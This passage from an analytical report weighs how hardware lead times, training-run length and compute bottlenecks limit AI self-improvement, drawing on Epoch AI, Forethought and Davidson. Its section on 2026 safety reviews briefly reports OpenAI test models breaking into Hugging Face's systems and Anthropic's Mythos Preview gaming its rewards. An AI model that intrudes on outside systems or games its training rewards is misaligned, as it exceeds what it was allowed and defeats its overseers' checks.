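Manufacturing lead times have shown much less sign of shrinking. In 2025 Epoch AI put the wait for new chip-making equipment at 12 to 18 months, not counting installation and ramp-up. US fabs built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to build on average, excluding permits and other preparation. Companies can start on permits before they have the money, and Epoch AI suggests that huge upfront spending, on the model of the Manhattan Project, could shorten timelines further, but it admits there is little evidence on how much time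 extra money saves.

### Cautious investors and slow construction

Investors' caution and physical delay both slow the growth of computing power, and Epoch AI's forecast combines them. The arithmetic above roughly separates them. If investors stopped waiting for results and kept multiplying their orders by 2.2 each year, while lead times grew as Epoch AI expects, the trillion-dollar stock would arrive 1.8 years late, in late 2032. The other three years of delay come from investors waiting to see whether each stage pays off.

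Recent financing suggests that investors will wait less than Epoch AI assumed. Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. Lenders provided about $15 billion of it for five data centres before construction began. Google and the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on much of the debt if tenants stopped paying, so lenders didn't rely on Anthropic alone. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and describes sites that already have a large power connection, permits and equipment as scarce.

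Investors became more cautious later in the year. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the biggest AI data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had just spent $31.8 billion more in a quarter than their operations brought in, so several of them now depend on savings or outside money. If companies do make cuts, the limit on computing power could quickly shift from construction back to finance.

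A company may cut its spending because suppliers deliver computing power late, even if its confidence hasn't fallen. Microsoft lowered its planned spending from $175 billion to $170 billion in October 2026, and Fitzgerald attributes the change to late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

AI progress would probably ease investors' caution faster than it would shorten physical delays. More useful AI systems bring in more revenue, which can reassure investors within months. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. AI systems might also improve building designs, and robots might speed up construction, but Epoch AI calls both possibilities very speculative and doesn't expect lead times to shrink enough to prevent a slowdown. If AI mainly makes investors more willing to spend, the same shortage of powered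 sites and fab capacity will limit what the extra money can buy, and some of it will go into higher prices instead of more chips.

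## The view that hardware starts slowly and then speeds up

People who hold the slow-start view agree that chips and factories take years. But they expect work on hardware to yield large enough improvements that the two chip loops would eventually accelerate, even if the software loop had already stopped producing improvements. Forethought makes the fullest case for this in the 2025 paper that divided AI self-improvement into three loops.

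### Two explosions that depend on hardware

If software alone can't sustain accelerating progress, Forethought sees two other ways to reach an intelligence explosion. In an AI-technology explosion, the software and chip technology loops together keep progress accelerating, while people still do the physical work. A full-stack explosion needs the chip production loop as well.

The two kinds of explosion that involve chips would begin less suddenly than a software explosion, because improvements to chips take longer to feed back into AI progress. Forethought expects anyone in a hurry to start with the quickest improvements, such as post-training, and then move on to chip designs that existing fabs can make. Meanwhile, they would look for faster ways to build fabs.

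Forethought puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% with the software loop alone, 75% with chip technology added, and 90% with all three loops. Since adding a loop can only help, these estimates imply a 25% chance that acceleration requires better chips but not more factories, a 15% chance that it requires both, and a 10% chance that it never happens. The figures are very rough and again leave out human obstacles.

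### Returns to hardware research

Forethought is more confident about hardware because hardware research seems to have higher returns, *r*, than software research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, start from an earlier estimate by Davidson. It implies that computation per dollar has recently doubled about five times for each doubling of all the research ever put into hardware. They then adjust this *r* of 5 in four steps:

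1. They lower it to 3, because AI would supply only the thinking, which they assume makes up 60% of what goes into hardware research.
2. They raise it to 6, because a developer with twice the computing power can train better AI researchers as well as run more of them.
3. They lower it to about 4, because the easiest improvements come first.
4. They lower it a little more, because experts argue that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

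The result is still well above 1, the level at which progress starts to accelerate. Even if the estimate of 4 were three times too high, *r* would be 1.3, slightly more than Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for software.

The first adjustment looks the least secure. It assumes that doubling the thinking always brings 60% of the benefit of doubling everything, even after AI has multiplied the thinking a thousandfold while the laboratories still have the same equipment. If chip researchers had to wait for that equipment, extra thinking would achieve much less. Davidson and colleagues call the paper a rough research note, and they give the chip technology loop only about a 65% chance of accelerating by itself, which is cautious given their central estimate near 4.

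For the chip production loop, Davidson and colleagues rely on a simple argument instead of historical data. Once robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much, so *r* is 1. If the robots also improve robot technology, *r* rises above 1. Scarce raw materials could pull it below 1, but they note that innovation has historically more than made up for such scarcity. They put the chance of acceleration from this loop alone at about 80%.

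All three loops would also be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to help research very little. In that case, adding hardware to disappointing software might not help much.

### How a slow loop can overtake a fast one

Suppose the software loop doubles effective compute in its first month but has an *r* of 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The chip technology loop needs two years for its first doubling but has an *r* of 4, so each doubling takes only 59% as long as the last. To allow for manufacturing delays, suppose also that no chip doubling can take less than a year.

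| | Doublings from software | Doublings from chips |
|---|---|---|
| First 39 months | 9 | 2 |
| Next 60 months | 3 | 5 |

Software is far ahead at first, and its total growth is still larger after eight years. But by the fourth year, each software doubling takes more than 14 months while each chip doubling takes 12, so chips contribute more of the growth from then on.

This example treats the loops separately, but in practice each would help the other. Better software or better chips would let more AI researchers run, and those researchers could improve both. Davidson and colleagues therefore add the returns together. With an *r* of 0.7 for software and 4 for chips, each doubling of research yields 4.7 doublings of effective compute. Even a chip *r* of 0.4 would bring the total above 1, so two loops that would each slow down alone could accelerate together. The sum leaves out manufacturing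 delays, so it doesn't show when the acceleration would begin.

### Room for better chips and more of them

A slow loop can overtake a faster one only if it doesn't run out of improvements first. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude in calculations per joule. The estimate uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per calculation, a perfect chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, about three million times as many as current chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.

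Only about two of the six orders of magnitude are available with the current kind of chip. Forethought takes its estimate of a 200-fold gain from Epoch AI. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, gives a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. A 200-fold gain is between seven and eight doublings, and the chip loop in the example above has used seven of them after about eight years. This comparison is loose, since *r* measures gains per dollar, not per joule. Further progress would then need a different technology, and probably new manufacturing machines, which take longest to develop. The chip technology loop might therefore slow down soon after it overtakes software.

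Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks that share could perhaps grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of 300,000-fold. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add another nine orders of magnitude. These limits are so distant that construction time would limit growth long before energy supply did.

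### When hardware delays would hold up progress

Forethought describes three scenarios, which it considers fairly plausible. They differ mainly in how far software gets before it needs help from hardware.

| Scenario | Software loop | Chip loops | When hardware delays matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Too weak to accelerate, even with better chips | A full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of 2020–2024 and later becomes extremely fast | From the start |
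| Bumpy | Improves rapidly by about 1,000-fold, then slows | Explosions begin somewhat slowly and later become extremely fast | After software slows |
| Rapid | Improves at least a millionfold | Explosions begin very quickly, because AI has already shortened the delays | Hardly at all |

The compute-supply view would look right for years in the gradual scenario, until growth accelerated sharply, while the software-first view would look right in the bumpy scenario until software progress slowed. During the first 1,000-fold improvement, people might not be able to tell whether they were in the bumpy or the rapid scenario.

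The length of the pause in the bumpy scenario would depend on when the hardware work began. Suppose rapid software progress lasted nine months and the first chips to benefit from it took two years to develop and make. The pause would last about 15 months if work on the chips began when the rapid software progress did, and the full two years if companies waited for software to slow before they turned to chips.

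### The one-year delay in the 2023 model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, had already included hardware delay in a detailed simulation. He estimated the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The median result was about three years. His model multiplies software quality, computation per dollar, and spending on the largest training run. As AI automates more tasks in the model, software and hardware research both speed up.

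In the model, a new chip design takes one year to reach the market, which is Davidson's average across two kinds of improvement. His optimistic value was zero, for designs that existing production lines can make almost immediately, and his pessimistic value was 2.5 years, for improvements that need a new fab.

An average delay is too long for a design that can go straight into production and too short for one that needs a new fab. It also stays the same throughout the simulation. Engineers would probably use up the quick improvements first, so the actual average could grow just as hardware became more important.

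A reader of the model pointed out online that if hardware improved quickly, ASML might need to expand its own plants before it could make enough machines to fill the new fabs. Davidson agreed that this could make the delay significantly longer, and that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware. He added that after a new chip reaches the market, it takes months or years to become a significant share of the world's computing power. These points suggest that the model makes hardware respond too quickly. But an extra delay wouldn't add its full length to the three-year result, because software and spending would keep growing in the meantime.

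### Whether AI would shorten the delays

Forethought expects AI progress to shorten the longer delays. This is most convincing in the rapid scenario, where software improves a millionfold before anyone has to rely on hardware. The argument is weakest in the gradual scenario, where the delays would slow progress most, because AI would have to speed up construction and manufacturing with roughly the abilities it already had.

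AI could more easily shorten a delay caused by a shortage of skilled people. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that such shortages will probably restrict the growth of chip manufacturing over the next decade, though they still consider a significant expansion plausible. AI could help before capable robots exist. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe a first phase of industrial growth in which AI directs human workers, followed by machines that reproduce themselves.

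Better instructions won't necessarily make a physical process faster. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticizes forecasters for thinking carefully about how capable AI could become but rarely about how hard particular technologies would be to develop. A much faster way to build a fab would be one of those technologies.

But the delays may not have to shrink very much. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work. Binder uses US government data on what each of 398 industries needs from the others, and assumes that manufacturing methods stay the same and that the economy reinvests everything it produces. With factories running day and night and no delays, output would double about every ten and a half months. With an average delay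 of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, it would double every 18 months.

Those are long delays. Builders add materials gradually, so the average item waits only about half the construction time, and a two-year average delay corresponds to roughly four years of construction. Binder thinks robot crews could plausibly finish large factories in three to six months, where most now take one to two years. (Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.)

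The result supports the claim that a loop with years of delay can still grow quickly. But it applies to an economy that has already automated all its labour and moved heavily into machinery, metals and construction, a change Binder expects to take the United States several years. It is also an average across industries, which makes it weak evidence about chips in particular, since EUV machines could still be scarce when steel and robots are plentiful.

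Davidson's earlier estimate for chips was slower. In the full *Takeoff speeds report* behind his 2023 model, he guessed that once governments and companies recognised AI's potential, the world could double its chip output about every three years. He based this partly on the time it takes to build a fab, assuming that the number of fabs could double in that time, though he thought this might be too optimistic. The computing power of AI chips sold has since doubled every nine months, but this doesn't show that fabs are being built faster, because the chips have improved and AI chips could take over capacity from other products. Davidson estimated that AI chips made up about $20 billion of the chip industry's $550 billion in yearly revenue.

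### Fruit flies and the speed of physical growth

Forethought uses fruit flies to suggest how fast hardware could eventually grow. At 29°C, a fruit fly develops from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. In a calculation Forethought calls naive, two flies could become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of a little over a day. Each new fly has a brain, so living things can double a stock of computing hardware within days. If machines could do the same, effective compute might double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as it was doubling when the paper appeared.

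Forethought offers this as a theoretical possibility, not a forecast. It warns that a fly's brain can't run whatever software someone chooses, and that more flexible computing hardware might take longer to make. But it would be surprised if evolution had found the fastest possible way to reproduce computing power. Forethought doesn't discuss the advantage flies get from growing on food other organisms have already made, whereas a chip industry has to start with ore and sand.

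Epoch AI accepts that fruit flies show physical things can double very quickly, but considers them weak evidence about AI. It prefers studies of specific designs, and cites Binder's study of a simple solar power system, which an economy with abundant robot labour could double within weeks. That study is more relevant to industry than fruit flies are, but it covers electricity rather than chips.

In a discussion of *The industrial explosion*, a commenter proposed using small, fast-breeding organisms to produce large amounts of living material. This material would merge and transform into large biological robots, which would build ordinary factories. Another participant replied that some faults in an engineered organism wouldn't appear until it had been running for weeks or months. Designers would have to wait that long to learn from each version, even if the organisms doubled every day.

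## How long it takes to train a successor model, and how short that could become

Training a new model takes far less time than making a new chip, but a three-month training run is still long if software is supposed to double in efficiency every few weeks. The speed of the software loop therefore depends on how much companies can shorten training runs and how much they can improve a model without training a new one.

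### Training runs since 2020

Epoch AI has collected training times for more than 100 AI systems. The six that used more than 10²⁵ calculations all trained for about three months. The table compares them with GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Published | Calculations | Days of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
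| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

Training Grok 3 took about 17 times as many calculations as training GPT-4, but slightly less time. xAI used its greater computing power for a much bigger run, although it could have finished a run of GPT-4's size sooner.

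Developers have some choice about how long a training run lasts, as smaller runs show. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi spent 180 days training Falcon-180B, while ByteDance did slightly more computation in 21 days with a system called MegaScale.

The newest entry in Epoch AI's collection dates from July 2025. Training durations are harder to find for the leading models of 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far, but not how long the run took. Chan and colleagues, also in 2026, still thought training could take three months or more.

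Companies have a reason not to let runs get much longer. A company that starts early gets more computation done by a given date, but it has to use older algorithms and chips. If algorithms and chips together become *G* times better each year, what a run of *T* years achieves by that date is proportional to:

*T* ÷ *G*^*T*

A training run can be too long, because one that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. If these together improve *G*-fold a year, the longest sensible run is 1 ÷ ln(*G*) years. A longer run would achieve less than one that started later and finished at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that chips improve 1.35-fold a year for the same price. *G* is then about 4, and the longest sensible run is 8.6 months. If algorithms instead doubled in efficiency every month, it would be about six weeks.

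Similar arithmetic suggests why companies haven't rushed to shorten their training runs. Cutting a run from three months to one on the same chips gives up two-thirds of the computation. Making up for that would take a year if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or about seven weeks if their efficiency doubled every month.

### Why release dates are a poor guide

OpenAI released GPT-4 almost three years after GPT-3, but trained it for only 95 days. Releases can also be much closer together than the length of a training run when companies develop models at the same time. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 set new records 16 days apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests.

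The time between a company's releases can be shorter than the time it takes to train a model. A company can train one model while it tests another, and it can release several versions of the same pretrained model with different post-training. For example, OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, but that doesn't show that it pretrained a new model in four months.

A model's announcement also often comes weeks or months after its training ends, according to Epoch AI. To allow for this delay, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* matches each period of research spending with the models released a quarter later.

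The relevant date for self-improvement is when a company's own researchers start using the new model, which can be well before its release. Companies have little commercial reason to announce that date.

### Safety reviews in 2026

Testing and safety review can also lengthen a cycle, as they did at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The delays mostly affected reinforcement learning (RL), the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

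In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept a larger RL run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

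OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI put further restrictions on Astra on August 7. Over the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models in the RL work it analysed fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. This suggests that a delay to one model can be much longer than the delay to research as a whole. The new safeguards also add an ongoing overhead. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors during research.

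*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three interruptions to Anthropic's RL work. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its RL tasks for about a month. In the summer, it paused the riskier tasks for several weeks. The April freeze is especially relevant to faster cycles because Anthropic had been producing new training tasks faster than it could vet them, and people had to judge each task that the automated checks flagged.

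If review takes a fixed amount of time, it takes up a larger share of the cycle as training gets shorter. If training takes 90 days and review takes 30, the cycle takes 120. Cutting training to 15 days shortens the cycle to 45, so a sixfold speed-up in training makes the cycle less than three times as fast. Companies could reduce this effect by reviewing a model while it trains, or by having AI do more of the reviewing.

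### The cost of one extra doubling

Davidson argues that software progress could keep accelerating even if each new model initially took three months to train, because companies can use some of their software improvements to shorten training. He makes this argument in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note.

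He starts by ignoring retraining. His median estimate is that once AI does all the research, software must double in efficiency about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. The number could be as low as two or higher than ten. (Five corresponds to an *r* of 1.25, close to Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for the returns to software research.)

Davidson then adds retraining, so a full cycle consists of improving the software and training a new model with it. For the cycle to become twice as fast, research and training must both take half as long. Five software doublings halve the research time, but training still takes as long as before, because companies normally use better methods to train a smarter model in the same time.

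A sixth software doubling can halve the training time, because it lets the company train an equally smart model with half as many calculations on the same chips. Progress therefore doubles in speed every six software doublings instead of every five, and Davidson concludes that acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

In this argument, retraining always adds one to the number of doublings needed to double the pace of progress, so it matters most when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. In Davidson's most aggressive case, doubling the pace would take one doubling without retraining and two with it. Progress that would have accelerated without retraining still accelerates with it.

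The argument assumes that research and training happen one after the other. In practice they overlap, so the estimate is somewhat pessimistic. The argument also assumes that a company can finish a smaller amount of training in proportionally less time. Davidson warns that if this is impossible, retraining could slow progress much more.

### A spreadsheet with a three-month start

Davidson's spreadsheet model in the same note gives a much longer delay. It starts just after a company has used 10²⁹ calculations over 100 days to train an AI system that can take over its research. The company then splits this computing power equally between research and further training. The AI workforce's productivity rises in proportion to the total training, measured in effective compute.

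Software progress in the model is already about ten times as fast as it was in 2025. In the main example, software would double in 35 days even if the workforce never became more productive than it was on the first day.

Training responds slowly at first because each new day adds little to the 100 days already done. After 60 days, total effective training has reached 1.6 times its starting level. It reaches 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200. (Those are the figures in Davidson's table. His text gives a 100-fold increase after 200 days, which doesn't match.)

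Davidson compares this with a model without retraining, in which every improvement takes effect at once. He measures how long each version takes to reach infinite software efficiency. Software would hit some limit before then, but the time is convenient for comparing how quickly progress accelerates.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Initial doubling time with a fixed workforce | Months to infinity without retraining | With a 100-day first run | With a 30-day first run |
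|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 | 10 | Not reported |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The results without retraining are close to a simple formula:

months to infinity ≈ doublings needed × initial doubling time ÷ ln(2)

For the four rows, this gives 8.7, 5.2, 3.2 and 1.1 months. Retraining then makes the process take 3 to 3.5 times as long if the first run lasted 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it lasted 30 days.

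The spreadsheet adds each day's training to the old total, as if the company could keep improving the same model, so it doesn't quite model retraining from scratch. A company that started again would get no benefit from a new run until the new model had overtaken the old one, so its first improvement would probably arrive later than in Davidson's table.

### Gradual or sudden automation

Retraining adds about 20% to the time in the theoretical argument and roughly triples it in the spreadsheet with a 100-day first run. Davidson attributes the difference to when companies shorten their training runs. In the spreadsheet, a run still takes 100 days when software progress is already ten times as fast, whereas in the theoretical argument companies have been shortening their runs all along, so training is already quick by then. The results with a 30-day first run lie between the two, which fits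 this explanation.

The spreadsheet is therefore the better guide if AI takes over research suddenly, and the theoretical argument if it does so gradually. So far the change looks gradual. By Anthropic's figures, AI's share of the company's research rose from a tiny fraction to about a quarter in roughly five months, which is quick but leaves time to adjust.

Companies had not started to shorten their largest runs by the time xAI trained Grok 3, but they would have a strong reason to do so once software progress sped up. If efficiency doubled every month, a 100-day run would be more than twice the longest sensible length, so the results for a 30-day first run seem more realistic. Even then, software would take 10 to 16 months to reach infinity in the two slower cases Davidson reports.

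### Spreading one run over more chips

Companies have enough computing power to train older models very quickly. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025), Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or about 31 hours per run. But Lee's figure is for many runs in parallel, and it doesn't show that all those chips could work together on one.

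Pretraining is a long series of updates to the model's weights. For each update, the chips process a batch of text, work out how the weights should change, and combine their results. The next update can't start until the new weights are ready. Suppose a 90-day run has 100,000 updates, or one every 78 seconds. To finish in nine days, the company must either complete each update in about 8 seconds or get the same result from 10,000 updates.

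With a bigger batch, more chips can share the work of each update. Each update is also more accurate, so the run needs fewer updates, but this benefit shrinks as the batch grows. In a common approximation, the number of updates is proportional to 1 + *C*/*B* and the total computation to 1 + *B*/*C*, where *B* is the batch size and *C* is a "critical" batch size that depends on the model and its data.

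If *B* starts equal to *C*, quadrupling the batch reduces the number of updates by only 37.5% but increases the total computation 2.5 times. A company in a hurry might accept that increase once, but each further quadrupling would save less time and add more computation.

The alternative is to make each update faster, which leaves the chips less time to exchange their results. If a model has a trillion weights and each change takes two bytes to store, every update produces two terabytes of data. A one-terabit-per-second connection between two data centres would take 16 seconds to send it. The chips can do other work during the transfer if each update takes 78 seconds, but they have to wait if it takes 8. The distance hardly matters, since light travels 1,000 km through optical fibre in about 5 milliseconds. Engineers can compress the data or combine results less often, but either may make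 the training less effective.

Companies have already overcome some of these problems. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters of chips, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. More chips also mean more breakdowns, but Meta reported that its Llama 3 training was productive more than 90% of the time.

The number of chips a company has can also limit how quickly it trains a model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the publication Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips. Nvidia's later H100 is about three times as powerful, so 100,000 H100s could in principle do the same calculations in eight days. But a run 100 times as large would occupy 800,000 H100s for months, so a company that can retrain last year's model quickly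 could still need a long run to train its successor.

### Learning from one attempt after another

Reinforcement learning is harder to speed up because the model learns from its own attempts. In each round, the model attempts a set of tasks, a grader scores the results, and the company updates the weights before the next round begins. More chips allow more attempts per round, but each attempt may take just as long because the model writes its answer one token at a time.

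If an attempt takes 100,000 tokens and the model writes 50 a second, the attempt lasts 33 minutes. A thousand consecutive rounds then take 23 days. If each attempt instead takes eight hours, perhaps because the model has to run an experiment, a thousand rounds take 11 months.

A company can shorten training by updating the model before the slowest attempts finish, though the model then learns from slightly outdated attempts. It can also use chips that generate tokens faster, or train on shorter tasks. DeepMind's AlphaZero trained for only one day, according to Epoch AI, by playing board games against itself, which a computer can do very quickly. A model learning to manage a week-long research project can't practise nearly as fast.

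Companies might also save time by changing the order of training. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the usual sequence as pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, and then RL, and examines how early RL could usefully begin. If RL could overlap with pretraining, the two stages would take less time in total, even if neither became shorter.

### Improving a model without retraining it

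Davidson thinks his model without retraining suits progress from better prompts, better use of tools, cheaper ways of running an AI model, and perhaps fine-tuning. If all software progress came from these, the middle case in his table would take 5 months instead of 16. The actual time would depend on how much of the progress came from them.

Epoch AI estimated that some post-training improvements were each equivalent to having 5 to 30 times more computing power, or 2.3 to 4.9 software doublings. One improvement at the upper end would provide nearly all of the five doublings Davidson thinks are needed to double the pace. But these were selected successes, and nobody knows how often a company could find another.

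Reasoning models provide broader evidence. Companies use RL to teach these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Since the first ones appeared in September 2024, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training, according to Epoch AI. Post-training explains only part of the difference, because reasoning models also use more computation for each answer and some have better pretraining.

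*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, argues that RL has raised capabilities while using only a fraction of total training compute. Transformer similarly says companies paused the rapid growth of pretraining partly because they had cheaper ways to improve performance.

Still, OpenAI built Astra on its largest training run yet, two years after its first reasoning models, which suggests that post-training can't replace bigger runs. Post-training probably improves models in the months between pretraining runs, with gains that shrink until a better pretrained model arrives. Running a model more efficiently immediately provides more AI researchers, but it doesn't make them smarter.

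### What AI companies could measure

The most useful evidence would be the dates when each new model's pretraining began and ended, when its post-training ended, and when the company's researchers first used it. Comparing these dates across several models would show whether training gets shorter as software progress speeds up, as Davidson's theoretical argument assumes. If training still took three months while progress became several times faster, his spreadsheet would be a better guide than that argument.

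Companies could test the limits of parallel training by training the same model on different numbers of chips. If quadrupling the chips cut the training time to about a quarter, companies could shorten runs by adding chips. If it cut the time by only a third, they would have to improve their training methods first.

A company could measure what post-training can do alone by keeping one pretrained model for a year and applying each new method to it. Comparing the result with the company's newest model would show how much retraining had added. It would also help to record the days spent waiting for safety review, excluding reviews that ran alongside other work.

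OpenAI has called for a requirement that AI companies publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. Its own report in September 2026 covered how much its researchers use AI agents, how many experiments they run and how often the agents succeed, but not how long it takes to train a model.

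## Whether AI research can advance on a fixed stock of chips

A company that could train a new model in a week would still need chips to test ideas for the next one. If AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by thinking more or thinking better, the years it takes to make better hardware won't slow software progress. If they can't, research will eventually speed up only as fast as companies add computing power, and any delay in building chips or factories will delay software as well.

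### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ percent more computing power per researcher. If σ is 0, adding researchers without adding chips produces no extra research.

The usual formula treats σ as constant. With equal weights on labour and computing power, it is:

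research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Labour, compute and research effort all start at 1. If labour rises to 100 while compute stays at 1, the effect on research effort depends on σ. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort rises to 1 ÷ 0.505, or about 1.98. Even infinite labour would raise it only to 2. When σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and research effort rises to 5.5², or 30.25, and would keep rising without limit as labour grew.

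| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30.25 | About 250,000 | None |

Any σ below 1 implies a ceiling on research effort, but that ceiling can be very high. With 100 times the labour, a σ of 0.83 gives more than half as much research effort as a σ of 1, but with a million times the labour it gives only about a fortieth as much. A bottleneck could therefore have little effect at the start of a software explosion and still stop it later.

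In his Forethought essay on compute bottlenecks, Davidson reports that estimates for other parts of the economy correspond to a σ of roughly 0.45 to 0.87. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7. If that value held for AI research, no number of researchers, however clever, could make software progress more than about six times as fast as it is now. Davidson considers a limit below ten times implausible, and thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. One reason is that AI researchers can run small experiments and stop them early, while a washing machine factory has no close equivalent. He adds that the economic estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and that they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones.

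These are good reasons to distrust the low estimates, but they don't establish a higher one. Davidson tentatively estimated a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. His range comes largely from his own judgement of how fast progress could become, informed by conversations with AI researchers.

### Opposite estimates from the same four companies

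Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company-year, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of computing power and the amount used for research. If companies choose the cheapest mix of people and chips, σ can be estimated from how that mix changed as wages changed relative to the price of computing power.

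When computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies responded by buying so much more of it per employee that wages became a smaller share of their costs, as one would expect if chips can easily replace people. The resulting estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

But a unit of computing power may be the wrong thing to count, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. In their other version, Whitfill and Wu therefore count how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute it uses for training. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so much that the cost of each experiment still rose, and it rose faster than wages. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their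 money on compute, so they probably had no good substitute for it. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

If σ is above 1, a software explosion is possible, provided that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each software improvement to make further improvements so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

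Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. The higher estimate fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. A value of 0.89 is low enough to imply a ceiling, though they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

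### The strength of the feedback in 2026

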